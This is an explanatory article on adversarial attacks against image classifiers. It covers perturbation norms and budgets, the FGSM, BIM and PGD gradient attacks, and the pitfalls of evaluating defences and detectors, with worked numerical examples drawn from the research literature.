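# Adversarial attacks on image classifiers, and how detection complements adversarial training

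## What an adversarial example is and what an attacker may know

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within a stated limit, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. In their 2018 tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter show a photograph that a classifier labels "pig" with 91% confidence. They then add a computed pattern, multiplied by 0.005. The picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier now labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence.

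The pattern looks like television static, but random static of the same strength would almost never change the label. This pattern does because an attacker computed it from the classifier itself.

### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In a greyscale picture, each pixel has one brightness value, from 0 for black to 255 for white. In a colour picture, each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue. Software usually divides each value by 255 so that it falls between 0 and 1. It then puts all the values in a fixed order in one list, a vector x. A second vector δ, of the same length, holds the change to each value, and the altered image is x + δ.

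A classifier is a function that takes x and returns one score for each class. Nearly all the classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which pass the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds some constants and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. The scores that come out of the last layer are the logits, Z(x). A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A final step, the softmax function, turns the logits into probabilities:

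F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. The label, C(x), is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit.

Suppose a toy classifier has only three classes and gives the pig photograph a logit of 4 for pig, 1 for airliner and 0 for cat. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, and the label is "pig". The percentages in Mądry and Kolter's example are probabilities calculated the same way. People call the highest one the model's confidence, but a label can be wrong even when confidence is high, as with the airliner in their example.

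### The loss, and its gradient with respect to the image

Training a classifier requires a loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier is on a given image. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. For an image of a pig, the loss is about 0.07 if the model gives "pig" a probability of 93.6%, and about 4.6 if it gives "pig" 1%.

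Training repeats one step a great many times. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, that is, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone grew slightly. Then it moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. But the loss depends on the image as well as on the weights, so one can also hold the weights still and ask how the loss would change if the image did. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, set out the two problems in nearly the same notation. With θ for the weights, y for the correct label and Δ for the set of changes the attacker may make, they are:

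- training: choose θ to minimise loss(θ, x, y)
- attack: choose δ from Δ to maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y)

The software that trains networks can compute either gradient, so the attacker needs hardly any new machinery.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image has one entry for every pixel value. The entry's sign shows whether raising that value raises or lowers the loss, and its size gives the rate. For small changes to the image, the loss changes by roughly the sum of each entry times the change to its pixel value.

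That sum explains how a change too faint to see can be enough. Suppose an image has 3,072 values and every entry of the gradient is either 0.2 or −0.2 (real gradients are far less even). Changing one value by 0.01, which is between two and three of the 255 brightness steps, moves the loss by 0.002. Changing all of them by 0.01, each in the direction its gradient entry indicates, moves the loss by about 6, more than the difference in loss between near-certainty and a 1% probability in the toy classifier. If a coin toss picks the direction for each value, most of the contributions cancel and the total is typically around 0.1. This is why the computed pattern changes the loss far more than the static does. The arithmetic holds only close to the starting image because a network is not a linear function, so many attacks take several small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

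### The discovery in 2013

The idea of deliberately fooling a classifier is older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces it to theoretical work from 1988 and two 2004 papers on linear spam filters. In 2013, two groups independently showed that an attacker could use gradients against neural networks too.

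Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) worked in computer security. Their paper *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, studied classifiers that sort files into legitimate and malicious. Their simulated attacker starts from a malicious file and follows the gradient to lower its "malicious" score, staying within a maximum distance from the original. Their main case was malware in PDF files, where an attacker can easily add content but can't easily remove any. To show the method visually, they also altered a handwritten 3 until a simple linear classifier labelled it 7, though it only weakly resembled a 7.

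The other group wanted to understand what deep networks learn. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, expected a good object recogniser to tolerate small changes, since a small change can't turn one kind of object into another. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network give a chosen wrong label to an image it had labelled correctly. For every network and image they tried, they found such a change that was hard to see. One figure shows randomly chosen photographs, all of which the network AlexNet labels "ostrich" after they are altered. They named these altered images "adversarial examples".

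Szegedy and colleagues also compared their computed changes with random noise on handwritten digits. The classifier still labeled 51% of the digits correctly under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them. They then increased the computed changes until no digit kept its correct label, which took changes only about a sixteenth as strong as the noise. A classifier can therefore cope well with typical disturbances and still fail on the worst one. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) included this point in their definition a year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, where they described the changes as "small but intentionally worst-case".

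### What the attacker wants

All of these attacks happen after training. Security researchers call this evasion at test time, as opposed to poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives the altered image x′ any label other than the correct one, so that C(x′) ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds only if x′ gets a label t that the attacker chose beforehand, so that C(x′) = t. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field by Biggio and Roli, calls these attacks "error-generic" and "error-specific". Given an image of a pig, an untargeted attacker raises the loss for the correct label, "pig", while a targeted attacker who chose "airliner" lowers the loss for that label. The targeted goal is harder, and can be much harder when there are many classes. ImageNet, for example, has a thousand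 classes, including more than a hundred breeds of dog, so an untargeted attack may only swap one terrier for another, and its success rate is not comparable to that of a targeted attack.

Biggio and colleagues pointed out that an image that only just crosses the boundary between two classes is a poor attack, since the defender can undo it by shifting the decision threshold slightly. A sensible attacker therefore keeps altering the image until the model gives the wrong label with high confidence.

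### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute its gradients exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send images to the model and observe its output, or make adversarial images using a different model and try them on the target. The output may be a full set of scores or just a label, and a label alone gives the attacker much less information.

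Vassilev and colleagues use "gray-box" for the many cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its weights. Biggio and colleagues simulated one such case in 2013. Their attacker knows what kind of classifier the target is and how it represents a file, but has neither the trained model nor its training data. So the attacker collects 100 files, labels them with the target, trains a substitute on them and computes the attack on the substitute.

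White-box access is a strong assumption, and few people who want to slip an image past a company's filter have the filter's weights. Researchers make the assumption anyway because it gives the worst case. If a defence really does withstand everyone who knows its parameters, it also withstands everyone who knows less, whereas success against a poorly informed attacker implies nothing about a better informed one. (Whether a given white-box attack was any good is a separate problem, and a large one.)

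Attackers outside the laboratory may not use gradients. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector of phishing webpages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, whose creators had used simple techniques like cropping, masking and blurring. White-box tests are more useful for measuring models than for showing what a typical attacker does.

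### The datasets and the two accuracies

Three collections of labelled images come up again and again.

| Dataset | Content | Image size | Values per image | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, greyscale | 28 × 28 | 784 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 10 |
| ImageNet | colour photographs | varies, often 224 × 224 | 150,528 at 224 × 224 | 1,000 |

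MNIST has 70,000 images and is the easiest of the three. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, caution against testing a defence on MNIST alone, because its security properties seem to differ from those of CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). ImageNet photographs come in many sizes, and each model shrinks or crops them to its own input size, which makes models harder to compare. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) had to make such comparisons for *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. The datasets are old but still in use. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy models lose when they are made robust, takes its robust models from RobustBench's CIFAR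 and ImageNet lists.

Both works report two figures for each model. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly under every change within the attacker's limit, which researchers call the perturbation budget. In symbols, C(x + δ) must equal y for every allowed δ. Robust accuracy can never be higher than clean accuracy, because the allowed changes include δ = 0, which leaves the image unaltered.

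Robust accuracy is harder to compute than clean accuracy because nobody can try every δ. Croce and colleagues note that for the usual kinds of budget the exact calculation is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, meaning that no known method does it quickly in all cases. In practice, researchers run attacks and count the images that the model still labels correctly. If a model labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack finds adversarial examples for 500 of those, the measured robust accuracy is 40%. If a second attack succeeds on 60 of the remaining 400, the figure drops to 34%. Robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound on the true value, so a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is.

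High clean accuracy also offers little reassurance. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over natural images, and the changes that fool a model are so rare among all possible changes that they barely affect this average. Mądry and Kolter compare them to a "needle in a haystack". Mądry and colleagues argue that adversarial examples are unsurprising because the training procedure does not include an adversary.

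### Two things to do with the altered pig

A defender who expects the altered photograph has two main options. The first is to build a classifier that still labels it "pig". The best-known method is adversarial training, in which the developer computes adversarial examples against the model as it learns and trains it on them with their correct labels. The second option is to add a detector that decides whether an input looks adversarial. If so, the system rejects the input without returning a label. According to Carlini and Wagner, researchers turned to detection because labelling adversarial examples correctly had proved so difficult.

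A robust classifier should also label the unaltered photograph "pig", and a detector should accept it, because a system that rejects too many unaltered images is of little use however many attacks it stops.

Correctly labelling a picture gives the person who submitted it an answer, while rejecting it only prevents a wrong one. How useful that is depends on the setting. A website that screens uploads can ask for another photograph or send the image to an employee, but a car approaching a stop sign has to act within a second or two.

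If the defender also uses a detector, the attacker needs an image that the classifier labels "airliner" and that gets past the detector, so the attacker's knowledge of the detector matters. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three cases. The attacker may be unaware of the detector, may know how the defender trained it but not its parameters, or may know the parameters too. They treat the first case as the weakest test, one that any detector ought to pass.

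## How much an attacker may change: norms and perturbation budgets

An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace a photograph of a pig with one of an airliner. The classifier would then be right to answer "airliner", and the attack would reveal nothing about its weaknesses. A perturbation budget rules this out by limiting the size of the change, δ. Researchers choose how to measure that size and set a maximum, ε. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) states the underlying assumption that such a small change does not alter the image's true class. This is mostly true at the usual budgets, but there are exceptions.

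### Four ways to measure a change

The usual measures are norms, which turn a list of numbers into a single size. If δᵢ is the change to the i-th value in the image:

- **L-infinity** is the largest |δᵢ|, the biggest change to any single value.
- **L2** is the square root of the sum of all the δᵢ², the Euclidean length of the whole change.
- **L1** is the sum of all the |δᵢ|, the total amount of change.
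- **L0** is the number of values that change at all. (Strictly speaking it isn't a norm, because doubling a change doesn't double the count.)

L1 and L2 both follow the formula (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with p = 1 and p = 2. As p grows, the largest entry dominates the sum, and in the limit the formula gives L-infinity. Researchers therefore call all three "Lp norms", and they call the set of all changes within a budget the "norm ball" or "Lp ball".

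Take a greyscale image of 4 × 4 pixels, all of them mid-grey (0.5), and brighten it in three different ways.

| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one pixel, by 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| four pixels, by 0.2 each | 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| all sixteen pixels, by 0.1 each | 16 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

An L2 budget of 0.4 allows all three changes. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 allows only the faint overall brightening. An L0 budget of 1 allows only the single bright dot, but the attacker could make that dot pure white, since L0 doesn't limit how much a pixel's value changes. An L1 budget of 0.8 allows the dot and the four-pixel patch but not the overall brightening.

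### The usual budgets

| Dataset | Norm | Budget | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L-infinity | 0.3 | every value may move by 76 of the 255 brightness steps |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 8/255 | every value may move by 8 steps |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.5 | the whole change may have length 0.5 |
| ImageNet | L-infinity | 4/255 | every value may move by 4 steps |

The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet budgets are the ones used by the RobustBench leaderboard. The L-infinity list for CIFAR-10 is the longest, with 98 robust models in *VanillaBench*, compared with 20 for L2 and 30 for ImageNet.

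The MNIST budget is much larger because bright digits on a black background stay readable under heavy noise. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read a digit under noise with an L-infinity norm of 0.3, whereas 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. At 0.5, an attacker can turn every image in any dataset into the same grey rectangle by moving every pixel value to 0.5, so no classifier can do better than guess. If a defence seems to do better than that, the attack was faulty.

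### Converting between norms

If an attacker changes all n values of an image by ε, the L2 length of the change is ε√n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the largest change within the L-infinity budget of 8/255 has an L2 length of 8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 0.0314 × 55.4 ≈ 1.74. That is about 3.5 times the usual L2 budget of 0.5.

Each budget allows changes that the other forbids. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can use all of it on one value and move that value by 127 brightness steps, sixteen times as far as the L-infinity budget permits. If the attacker spreads the same 0.5 evenly, each value moves by only 2.3 steps, less than the L-infinity limit.

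The conversion also depends on the size of the image. On ImageNet, at 224 × 224 pixels, a change of 4/255 in every value has an L2 length of about 6.1, although each value moves only half as far as on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, a change of 0.3 in every value has an L2 length of 8.4.

Results under different norms are not comparable. In *VanillaBench*, mean robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 76% for the models tested with an L2 budget of 0.5 and 53% for those tested with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The two lists contain different models, and *VanillaBench* describes the L2 budget as the weaker threat, so the higher figure doesn't show that those models are better defended. According to Carlini and colleagues, an attack breaks a defence claimed to be robust up to an L2 length of 1.5 only if it stays within that limit, although a successful attack under another norm is still worth knowing about.

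### What an L1 budget leaves open

A budget limits the size of a change but lets the attacker choose how to distribute it. L1 attacks tend to put large changes in a few places. To find out whether they need to, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the L1 budget and added a cap on the change to any single value. Their L1 budget for CIFAR-10 was 4, which is enough to take four values all the way from 0 to 1, or to move all 3,072 values by a third of a brightness step.

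They ran three attacks on six ordinarily trained models, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet. For each of the 18 combinations, they looked for the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success. That cap was never above 32/255, and in two cases was as low as 2/255. At these caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the typical largest change to a single value fell by 80%. For example, one attack on a CIFAR-10 model succeeded on 96.0% of images without a cap and 92.7% with a cap of 16/255.

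Applying the cap during the attack's search worked far better than trimming the large changes from a finished attack, in one case by 88 percentage points. In one ImageNet setting, the capped attack succeeded more often than the uncapped one, 67.3% against 63.5%. The uncapped attack could have made every change that the capped one made, so its lower success rate must be due to a worse search.

Adversarially trained models varied more in how they responded, so no single cap suits every model. But for ordinary models, one attack can change a few pixels conspicuously while another, with the same L1 budget and nearly the same success rate, changes many pixels faintly. A detector built to spot a few conspicuous pixels could well miss the fainter, more widespread changes.

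### Changes within the budget that alter the right answer

Some published tests use budgets so large that the original label is no longer a reliable description of the image. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram et al., 2020) presents a detector that, at several layers of the network, finds an image's nearest neighbours in a labelled collection and checks whether their classes fit the predicted label. The paper also presents an attack on this detector that penalises the squared L2 length of the change but sets no fixed limit on it.

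Tramèr pointed out in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022) that the MNIST results covered perturbations up to an L2 length of 8.9. At that distance, the detector missed at most 5% of adversarial images while rejecting at most 20% of clean ones. But 8.9 is much more than the average distance between an MNIST digit and the nearest digit of another class. (Carlini and colleagues put the median distance at less than 9.) So an attacker who starts from a 3 can often submit a genuine 7, and a detector that accepts clean images has to accept it. The high detection rate shows only that the attack used in the test failed to find such images.

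The problem also arises at the standard MNIST budget, an L-infinity distance of 0.3. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes attempts to change which digit people see while staying within a budget. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for a similar image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the original to resemble it. A change counted as a success if more than 70% of the people who labelled the result agreed on a new digit. At 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of the digits and changes made by hand on 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. Under L0, changing only 20 pixels turned one 3 into a 5.

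A model that still labels that 5 as a "3" is wrong, even though it counts as robust by the usual definition. Tramèr and colleagues tested a model with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test digits, no change up to 0.4 could alter the model's correct answer. It agreed with people on only 12% of the handmade images. A better measure of distance would help, but a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. With a perfect measure, images of the same class would always be closer together than images of different classes, so one could label any image correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

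For CIFAR-10, the best evidence is a small human study in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Their best model had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at L-infinity 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, so it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the altered versions of these images and marked each answer as high or low confidence. The three people then labelled the unaltered originals.

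Bartoldson and colleagues treated an altered image as valid if at least two of the four human judges gave it the original label, or if one judge did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the judges made the same mistake as the model because the altered image looked like, for example, a dog instead of a horse. The others were too unclear to identify.

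The paper's estimate that about 10% of images no longer fit their label comes from a separate calculation. It assumes that people would correctly label the 7,371 images that the model got right, and adds the average number that people got right among the rest. This gives a human accuracy of 90.46% on all 10,000 images, close to the ceiling that the paper projects for ever larger models. The attack doesn't account for all of the remaining 9.5%, because the reported figures imply that people also mislabelled more than a tenth of the original versions of the other 2,629 images. A better estimate is probably 7.3%, the share of the test set made up by the 727 invalid images.

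The study had only three judges, all from the team that ran it. The images also came from attacks on an unusually robust model, and earlier work that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that such attacks fool people more readily than attacks on ordinary models. The result may not carry over to other models or datasets. It still matters for reading the leaderboard, because excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

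The perturbation budget also affects the choice between classifying and detecting. If an attacker may alter a picture of a horse so much that it looks like a dog, we can't reasonably expect a classifier to answer "horse", but a detector can still reasonably reject the picture.

### Do norm balls describe real attackers?

Even when a change leaves an image's correct label the same, a real attacker may have no reason to keep it small. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued this in detail in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, where they distinguished attackers by what they are free to submit. Some must preserve the content of a particular image, some must avoid looking suspicious, and some, like spammers, must get a certain message across. Others can submit anything. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make unnoticeable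 changes, and found no compelling example. People who illegally stream a boxing match crop the video or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can hold up anything to its camera, and someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over.

Norms are also a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images it is a large change in every Lp norm. Conversely, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet photograph using a change with an L2 norm of 19, while random noise with the same norm left the goldfinch visible. Patches, which change a small area of the image by any amount, don't fit the framework well either. Researchers usually measure a patch by its number of adjoining pixels, but Tramèr notes that this isn't a proper distance,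 because two small patches in opposite corners add up to a change that no small patch can make.

Gilmer and colleagues backed their argument with an experiment on an MNIST model that Mądry and others had trained to withstand L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. Nobody had broken the model within that budget. When Gilmer and colleagues let an attack change the background by any amount, but not the digit, the model's robust accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the model after a median of six tries, and required no knowledge of the model.

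They also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Defences that lower clean accuracy make this easier. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with the emphasis on errors on such images. He thought it also matters whether attackers can find an error easily, repeat it and use it against other models. In his view, developers should weigh clean against robust accuracy according to how often they expect an attack.

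According to the same paper, Goodfellow and his co-authors meant the norm ball as a toy problem in 2014. It was easy to score because every image close to a labelled one could be given the same label, and they hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems. By 2018 the best solutions trained directly for the norm in question and didn't seem to carry over.

Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, replied in 2019. They agreed that the norm-ball test is "highly limited" and doesn't match real threats, but argued that a defence needs a precise claim that an experiment could disprove, and that a norm with a budget provides one. They also said that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still defend the norm ball as a necessary but not sufficient condition for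 robustness, and say that even this toy problem remains largely unsolved. They contrast it with research on language models, where attackers usually face no such limit and defences have become harder to compare.

The reply is convincing for an attacker who uploads image files, because they can set every pixel value exactly and so can make any of the small changes in the norm ball, as well as larger ones. It is weaker for an attacker who puts stickers on a road sign and can't control individual pixel values in the camera's picture. In either case, passing the test doesn't show that a model can cope with a cropped image or a patch.

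## Attacks that follow the sign of the gradient: FGSM, BIM and PGD

An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, and an L-infinity budget lets them change each value by up to ε. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), in 2014. It computes the gradient once and takes one step. The basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) repeat this process many times.

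### The best single step

Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image x. In symbols, the earlier rule for small changes is:

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

FGSM treats this approximation as exact and makes the sum as large as the budget allows. Each δᵢ appears in only one term and has its own limit, so the attacker can decide each one separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε, and if it is negative, the best choice is −ε. The size of gᵢ doesn't matter, because moving one value all the way to its limit leaves the others just as much room. The result is:

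x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

The approximate loss rises by ε times the sum of the |gᵢ|, the largest increase possible within the budget. In practice, the attacker then clips the result to keep every pixel value between 0 and 1.

Whether the best step uses the sign of the gradient depends on the norm. An L2 bound limits the combined size of the changes to all the values, so the attacker should change a value more where the gradient is large. The best step is then proportional to the gradient g.

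### A linear model with 3,072 inputs

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results to get a score. It labels the image "pig" if the score is above zero and "airliner" if it is below. One image of a pig scores 0.5.

With a budget of 8/255, the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003. Together, the 3,072 changes lower it by 0.96, to −0.46, and the classifier outputs "airliner". This assumes that no value is close enough to 0 or 1 to be clipped. A budget of just over 4/255 would have been enough to change the output.

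If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, the score typically moves by only 0.0003 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The noise would have to move the score about 29 times as far as that to overturn a margin of 0.5, which essentially never happens.

The gap between the signed step and random noise widens as images get larger. With four times as many inputs and weights of the same size, the signed step moves the score four times as far, but random noise moves it only twice as far. Goodfellow and colleagues give the effect of the signed step as εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs.

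### What FGSM did to the models of 2014

For a model with a single linear score, FGSM finds the worst change exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the test images. With an L-infinity budget of 0.25, FGSM raised the error rate to 99%.

They also attacked models that recognise all ten MNIST digits, with the same budget:

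| Model | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence in the errors |
|---|---|---|
| linear model with a softmax | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| maxout network, a deep network made of linear pieces | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF network, which is confident only near stored examples | 55.4% | 1.2% |

On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% and assigned its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. The budget was 0.1, but on rescaled pixel values, so it isn't comparable to today's budgets. Combining twelve MNIST networks into one classifier hardly helped, leaving an error rate of 91.1%. Training a network on images with random noise of ±0.25 in every pixel hardly helped either, leaving an error rate of 86.2%.

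These figures are now only of historical interest, because the models were not trained to resist attacks. Against models with such training, FGSM often fails to find adversarial examples that exist.

### How a single step goes wrong

FGSM uses the gradient of the loss at the original image to choose a perturbed image some distance away. If the loss curves between the two images, the gradient may be different at the perturbed one.

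Take an image with only two pixel values, a budget of 8 brightness steps for each, and a model that gives the wrong label once the loss has risen by 2. Let a and b be the changes to the two values, and suppose the loss rises by:

0.2a + 0.025b(a − 3)

At the original image, the loss rises by 0.2 per unit of a and falls by 0.075 per unit of b. FGSM therefore sets a to 8 and b to −8. The linear approximation predicts a rise of 2.2, enough to fool the model, but the real rise is only 0.6. FGSM has moved b the wrong way, because raising b increases the loss once a is greater than 3.

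An attacker who moves each value by 2 at a time and recomputes the gradient after every step makes the same mistake at first, then corrects it:

| Step | a | b | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 4 | −4 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 6 | −2 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 1.85 |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | 2.10 |

The attack succeeds at the sixth step. Two more steps bring b to 8 and the rise to 2.6, the highest value within the budget.

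The loss of a real network can curve much more sharply than this. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and others plotted the loss around individual images for networks trained on examples from one-step attacks. Training had made the loss curve so sharply near the images that the gradient there pointed the wrong way, so one-step attacks failed even though adversarial examples lay in other directions.

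### BIM: small steps with a limit

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced BIM, an attack that repeats the FGSM step, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. BIM starts from the unaltered image and moves every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign. After each step, it clips every value to within ε of the original and to the valid pixel range.

"Adversarial examples in the physical world", the paper that introduced BIM, uses a step size α of one brightness step and repeats the step ε + 4 or 1.25ε times, whichever is smaller, where ε is the most a pixel value may change. For an ε of 8 brightness steps, that means 10 repetitions, two more than a pixel value needs to reach its limit. The number was kept low to save computing time, but this leaves the attack little room to change direction.

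A variant picks the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability and lowers the loss for that class instead of raising the loss for the correct one. On ImageNet, this avoids trivial errors in which the model confuses similar breeds of dog.

Kurakin and colleagues tested the attacks against Inception v3 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved the network's accuracy with a budget of only 2/255, but increasing the budget had almost no further effect until 32/255. BIM was more effective at every budget below 48/255, and its least-likely-class variant made the network misclassify most images even at small budgets. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that FGSM mostly adds stronger noise as the budget grows, while the iterative attacks find finer patterns. They also printed adversarial images and photographed them with a phone, and the network still misclassified many of the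 photographs.

### PGD, step by step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard version of the iterative attack. Projected gradient descent is an older, general method for optimising a function within limits. (The name says "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.) For an L-infinity budget, the attack works as follows:

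1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to every pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the altered image.
3. Move every value by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the budget by returning any value that has moved more than ε from the original to the nearest allowed value. Clip all values to the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
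6. Restart from a new random point, and count the attack as successful if any of the runs fools the model.

With a budget of 8, a pixel with an original brightness of 100 may range from 92 to 108. Each step changes it by 2. If the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient is positive, the first step takes it to 107. The second would take it to 109, but the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient then turns negative, the next step takes it to 106. A pixel with an original brightness of 250 can't go above 255, even though the budget would allow 258.

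PGD differs from BIM only in that it starts at a random point and can be restarted from others. Restarting BIM would give the same result, because it always starts at the original image. A random start also moves the attack away from the immediate surroundings of the image, where the gradient may be misleading. Under an L2 budget, PGD steps along the gradient rather than its sign, and the projection scales down the whole change if it exceeds the budget.

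Mądry and colleagues tested the attacks on two models they had trained on PGD examples, a defence that a later section covers. The table gives the share of images each model still labelled correctly.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 40 steps on MNIST, 7 on CIFAR-10 | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| PGD, 100 steps on MNIST, 20 on CIFAR-10 | 91.8% | 45.8% |
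| PGD, 100 steps and 20 restarts | 89.3% | not reported |

Anyone who had tested the CIFAR-10 model with FGSM alone would have overestimated its robust accuracy by at least 10 percentage points.

PGD follows the local gradient to increase the classifier's loss, so it could easily get stuck at a low local maximum. To find out how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at maxima that were far apart, but nearly all the maxima around a given image had similar loss values. They conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients would find much higher maxima, though they acknowledged that a few isolated ones could exist. Their evidence also comes from their own networks, and PGD can fail badly against a defence that distorts the gradients.

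### Steps, restarts and the choice of loss

PGD is a family of attacks, and a careless choice of settings can make it weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a CIFAR-10 defence that combined several networks, with a reported robust accuracy of 48% at a budget of 0.01. Tripling the attack's step size lowered that to 26%. Using 50 steps lowered it to 20%, and using 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Running the attack three times on each image lowered it to 7%.

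The attack can't cross the allowed region in a limited number of steps if they are too small, and it jumps from one side to the other if they are too large. Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on MNIST. Both added up to more than ε, so the attack could turn back. According to Carlini and colleagues, the number of steps needed grows with the budget and shrinks as the steps get larger. For a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, with steps of one brightness level, they expect white-box attacks to settle within 100 or 1,000 steps. They recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack doesn't succeed more often. Some newer attacks adjust the step size automatically, and others add momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps' direction.

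Restarts can strengthen an attack even when extra steps barely do. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) reports that raising the number of steps to 100 lowered its CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator who used 100 steps and 1,000 restarts got 52.9%. The outside test covered only 1,000 images, so chance may account for some of the difference. Still, extra restarts can't weaken the attack, because it needs only one successful run per image.

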